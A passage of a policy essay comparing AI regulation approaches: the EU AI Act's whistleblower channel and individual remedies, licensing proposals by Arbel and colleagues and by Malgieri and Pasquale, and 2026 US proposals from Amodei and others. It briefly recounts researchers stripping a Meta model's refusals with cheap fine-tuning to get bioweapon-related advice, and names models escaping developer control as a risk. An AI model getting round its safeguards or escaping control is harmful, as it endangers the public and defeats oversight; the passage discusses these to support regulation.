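Employees often have that evidence. An engineer may know, for example, that her company ignored its own safety margin, which no member of the public could find out. In November 2025 the Commission opened a secure channel for employees to report to the AI Office. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) notes that contractors, shareholders and board members can use it too. People who report can stay anonymous and still answer officials' questions through a protected inbox. Those who reported before August 2026 took a considerable risk, because legal protection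 against retaliation began only then (Digital Watch, *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*).

The bookkeeper cannot use the whistleblower channel, because she has no professional connection with the provider. She also cannot make a complaint under Article 89 or require the scientific panel to consider her case. She can tell the provider what happened, and under the Code the provider should monitor feedback and make it easier for outsiders to report serious incidents. She can also ask a campaign group to collect similar cases and send them to the AI Office, which may read them, though no procedure requires it to act. She has no right to see the provider's full report on its model and can read only whatever summary the provider publishes.

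If the AI Office investigated and the provider corrected the model, later applicants with gaps in their careers would get fairer scores from every product that used the corrected version. But the employer that rejected the bookkeeper would not have to reopen her application. She would still need Article 22 or discrimination law for that, because the AI Act's right for individuals, in Article 86, entitles her only to an explanation.

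## Proposals for approval before training or release

The AI Act lets a provider assess its own model and release it without official approval. Under a licensing system like the one aircraft makers already work under, the provider would need someone else's approval before releasing a model or, in some versions, before training it.

### Regulating the technology as well as its uses

In 2023 an IBM representative told a US Senate committee that Congress should regulate uses of AI, such as deciding on credit or screening job applicants, rather than the underlying technology. Many safety laws also regulate use, including speed limits for cars and bans on guns in schools. The American law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin call IBM's approach myopic in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They want "systemic" regulation, which would cover AI as a technology from its design and training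 onwards.

They argue that some risks exist wherever the technology operates. A system that can infer private details from someone's metadata threatens privacy whoever runs it. Legislators also cannot pass a separate law for each risk without leaving gaps, because there are too many risks. Developers cannot ensure that people use a general-purpose system only as intended, and some harms will be so new that no legislator could have written a rule against them. A review of the whole system might still catch such harms.

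Arbel and colleagues' best evidence concerns unintended use. Meta had trained a model at an estimated cost of $5 million. When researchers at MIT asked it how to acquire the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it, the model refused. The researchers then removed its safeguards with about $200 of fine-tuning, a short round of further training, and the model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues note that such advice is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. But once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards on their own computer and leave little trace, so a regulator has to act before publication.

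The argument from inherent risk is weaker for discrimination. Arbel and colleagues write that sorting people using historical data inherently leads to discrimination. But a model harms a job applicant only when someone uses it to assess her, and a rule for recruitment software can cover that use. The regulator knows which companies sell the software and can compare how it scores different groups.

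Arbel and colleagues accept that nobody knows whether AI will do more good than harm. When probabilities are this uncertain and the worst outcome is a catastrophe, they favour "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that without licensing, a new model brings €10 billion of benefits if it is safe and costs €100 billion if it is dangerous. Licensing delays the model, so a safe one brings only €6 billion, but regulators stop a dangerous one at a cost of €1 billion. The worst outcome is a loss of €100 billion without licensing and €1 billion with it, so licensing is the maximin choice.

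Maximin gives this answer however unlikely the danger is. By expected value, licensing is better in this example only if the model has more than about a 4% chance of being dangerous. Arbel and colleagues reply that regulation is not a ban, and that future generations can still choose to speed up. This reply is strong when the worst case is human extinction, but weaker when it is a large financial loss that a society could recover from.

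They propose seven principles:

1. Regulate AI as a technology, not only its applications.
2. Require oversight and approval before companies develop or deploy a system.
3. Make national rules compatible with international ones, but do not wait for them.
4. Support research on alignment, and perhaps require AI companies to invest in it.
5. Use several kinds of regulation, so that the failure of one does not lead to catastrophe.
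6. Cover at least the most obvious routes to harm, such as voice cloning and systems that improve themselves.
7. Let American states experiment alongside the federal government.

The second principle would change the most. It would have regulators supervise a system's architecture, objectives, training, testing and deployment, because an error at any stage might be impossible to fix later. Arbel and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which a bug reversed the sign of the score used to train a model, so the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that people had been told to rate lowest. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. An inspector who saw only the finished model would also have caught this fault, because the output was obviously bad. Supervising training matters more for faults that do not show in the output.

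### Malgieri and Pasquale on licensing

Arbel and colleagues take much of their licensing scheme from *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue that developers should have to justify high-risk systems before anyone uses them. They think lawsuits and fines come too late. Victims struggle to trace a harm to a particular company, enforcement is slow, and the penalty may be too small to deter anyone. With licensing, a developer would first have to show that its system is, for example, safe, accurate and non-discriminatory.

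This would help the bookkeeper whom recruitment software rejected. Before selling the software to any employer, the vendor would have to show that the software did not mark people down for years spent caring for children. The bookkeeper would not have to suspect anything, find evidence or complain.

A general-purpose model is harder to license in this way because companies keep finding new uses for it. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a firm might need approval each time it applies an AI system in a new context. If companies built 20,000 products on one model and an official needed 40 hours to assess each, the assessments would take 800,000 hours, or a year's work for about 400 officials. Licensing only high-risk uses, as Malgieri and Pasquale propose, would greatly reduce the number of assessments. But it would not prevent criminals from using a model to attack a hospital, for example,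 because they would not apply for a licence.

### The American proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for independent experts to test the most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that he compared this testing to aircraft inspection and wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a model.

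Another blueprint from a frontier developer that month would have required the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate each frontier model before release. But CAISI could not have blocked a release, and the developer could have released the model if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the effectiveness of such a requirement is limited by CAISI's capacity. If five companies each released six models a year, and each evaluation took eight people six weeks, CAISI would need 32 evaluators working 45 weeks a year. If it had 16, about half the models would be released before it had finished testing them.

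In July two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, under which licensed outside evaluators would assess AI companies for catastrophic risks. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft, which would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

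Evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report it. The department could not stop the model on its own authority. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department would have to make its own detailed case to a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

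The word "imminent" would exclude many of the risks that worry people most. The department, like a claimant seeking an injunction, would struggle to persuade a judge that an unlikely disaster was imminent, however many people it might kill.

Amodei's next proposal was much stricter. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and "pacing" the frontier. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes them in more detail. Companies would have to assess a frontier model when they started training it or using it internally, not only when they sold it. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test the models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release.

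Amodei would also have an agency block models that reach certain capability levels without matching safety and security measures. Parekh calls the combination close to a licence to train, because the government could act without showing an imminent risk.

| Proposal | What triggers control | Who assesses | Who must prove what | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbel and colleagues | Developing a system or using it in a new context | A regulator | The developer must justify the system | The regulator |
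| Malgieri and Pasquale | Use of a high-risk system | A licensing agency | The developer must justify the system | The agency |
| Developer's blueprint, June | Release of a frontier model | CAISI | The developer need not prove anything once the deadline passes | CAISI cannot |
| Anthropic's draft, October | An imminent risk of catastrophe | Registered evaluators | The Commerce Department must persuade a court | A federal court |
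| Amodei's outline, November | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | Agencies or licensed testers | The developer must match safeguards to capabilities | A government agency |

The burden of proof probably matters most, because evidence about frontier models is often inconclusive. In the earlier hospital test, 20 attempts narrowed the model's true success rate only to between about 3% and 38%, and the dangerous tier began at 25%. Neither the developer nor the government could prove whether the rate was above or below 25%, so the model would go on sale if the government had the burden of proof, but not if the developer had it.

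The burden of proof also affects how much testing companies do. A developer that had to prove its model was below the tier would have a reason to run 100 attempts. If 15 succeeded, the plausible range for the success rate would narrow to between about 9% and 24%, and the model would pass. If the government had the burden, the developer would do better to test as little as the law allowed.

### Reactions since October

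Safety advocates disliked Anthropic's October draft. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because evaluators would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests instead that the government could assess frontier companies itself, perhaps faster and more independently, because there are only about five.

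The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, and prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further.

Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes. Companies would raise these limits only as safeguards were shown to work. As Parekh notes, Altman and Brockman gave the government no role in enforcing the limits. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September.

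Amodei's speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), though it has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The shorter wait shows why a voluntary commitment is a poor substitute for a law. A company that waits longer than its competitors falls behind, whereas a legal minimum would delay them all.

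Congress has not passed any of these proposals. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders want legislation. However, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) predicts a cool response from President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation and would have to sign any bill.

### Objections to licensing

IBM's point that safety depends on use is partly right. The same answer about how a virus spreads may help a nurse or a terrorist, and a model's danger also depends on its safeguards and on who can reach it. A regulator who examines only the model therefore misses much of what determines the risk. But IBM's conclusion does not follow, because people who would misuse help with weapons ignore rules on use, so that help needs to be controlled at the model. Arbel and colleagues still say that rules on use will often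 be appropriate. Recruitment is a good example, since employers can change how they use a model without the provider retraining it.

Another objection is that licensing protects large companies from competition. If compliance cost €20 million a year, it would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with annual sales of €40 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of €40 million. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" in October 2025, and Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company's support for regulation attracts this charge.

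Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California does from its strictest duties, but exempting a small company whose model can attack hospitals would defeat the purpose of the law. A test based on capability is more sensible, because a start-up whose model is far below the dangerous level would have little to prove. Some burden on new competitors would remain, but it seems worth accepting for the most dangerous capabilities.

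Capture can also mean that companies write weak rules for themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but asks why the company winning that race should decide how to slow it. The October draft makes this worry more plausible than Sacks's version, since it would have made Anthropic's own models hard to block. There is an innocent explanation for part of the draft. Hashim thinks it reflects Anthropic's experience of a capricious executive branch, and a company could reasonably want a judge to protect it from a hostile official. Letting the company appeal to a court after the agency had blocked a model would offer much of that protection without leaving a dangerous model on sale while the court decided.

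Regulators also know less than developers do, which was Shavell's main argument for relying on liability. Licensing can reduce the gap because a developer must hand over evidence justifying its model to get approval. Amodei's evaluators would have the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside banks, so they could see test results that the company left out of its report. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may come to share its outlook, so the agency would probably need to rotate them. Arbel and colleagues add that development involves more human choices than later use does, which gives regulators more to examine and more opportunities to step in.

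Tests before release can also miss what a model does afterwards. The MIT researchers needed only $200 to change how Meta's model behaved, and Arbel and colleagues describe programmers who connected existing models to other software to spread disinformation. A test of the original model would not have covered either change. A regulator could require new approval for major changes and withdraw a licence if monitoring revealed a problem. That works when the provider runs the model on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A regulator should therefore test what a model can do with its safeguards removed before approving the release of its weights.

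Approval before training is even harder than approval before release, because there is no model to test. An official can examine the company's plan, its security and the results it has promised to watch for, but can only guess what abilities the model will have. A single approval at the start would therefore achieve little. The agency would need to check the model at intervals during training and be able to stop the run.

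Some critics think a national licence is not enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development while it tries to negotiate one. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Arbel and colleagues agree that international cooperation is necessary but argue that national rules make it easier by showing other governments that a country is serious. A national licence would not bind anyone in China, but it could still prevent accidents at American companies.

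### Kaminski's warning about risk regulation

Licensing would not necessarily help someone harmed by an approved system. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, describes how lawmakers have turned to "risk regulation", in which an expert agency usually tries to reduce harm across society instead of giving individuals compensation or a way to challenge what happened to them. She accepts that this suits AI in some respects, because the harms are often widespread, hard to trace to a cause, and still in the future.

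But risk regulation also comes with what she calls "policy baggage". It assumes that society should use the technology and only needs to fix its faults, so regulators may never ask whether an employer should score applicants by computer at all. It also deals poorly with harms that are hard to quantify, such as damage to dignity or autonomy.

Suppose human recruiters wrongly reject 3% of a million applicants, and a new tool wrongly rejects 2%. A regulator who compares the totals will approve the tool because it wrongly rejects 10,000 fewer people. But approval does nothing for the 20,000 people the tool still wrongly rejects, and might even hurt them if the employer could answer every complaint by saying that the tool was approved.

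Kaminski mainly criticizes the milder kind of risk regulation, in which companies largely assess their own systems. Licensing is stricter and lets regulators refuse a system outright. But a licence also applies to the system rather than the person, so it leaves the same gap unless the law fills it. Kaminski wants risk regulation to include both precautionary rules and liability. Arbel and colleagues likewise want lawsuits to continue alongside licensing, because an injured person should not have to petition the government and hope that it acts. They also expect lawsuits to give early warning of dangerous systems. According to Parekh, Amodei similarly holds that complying with the rules should not shield an AI company from liability.

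### Replacing review rights or keeping both

A government that introduced licensing might want to drop the right to human review as an unnecessary expense. The loss of protection would depend on the kind of harm.

In the recruitment example, the software wrongly rejects 2,000 people a year because they spent time caring for children. If testing before approval caught most of the bias and cut wrongful rejections to 400, it would help 1,600 people, most of whom would never have complained. If one in 100 of the remaining 400 asked for a review, as assumed earlier, there would be only four requests, so licensing is clearly the more powerful remedy here.

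But dropping the right to review would leave those four people without a way to get their applications reconsidered, and it would save employers very little. The regulator would also lose four reports about a fault that its own tests had missed. With both systems in place, employers could send the regulator the outcome of every successful review, which would help it decide what to test when the licence came up for renewal. A licence would mean that the tool works well enough in general, but the tool could still be wrong about the bookkeeper. A reviewer could therefore overrule it without contradicting the licence, though an employer might complain that the reviewer was second-guessing an approved tool.

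The right to human review adds almost no protection against a model that can break into hospital networks, because patients have no decision to contest. Preventing such an attack depends on whether somebody tests the model properly and can stop its release. Keeping the right to review makes neither of these harder, so the danger from such a model is no reason to take the right away from the bookkeeper.

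The two could still conflict in political bargaining if companies accepted licensing only in return for protection from other laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that a federal safety law should override state law only on the safety matters it covers, leaving states free to regulate issues such as consumer protection. Under a law that narrow, the bookkeeper could probably still bring a discrimination claim. A broader law could remove her claim in exchange for testing for a danger unrelated to her job application.
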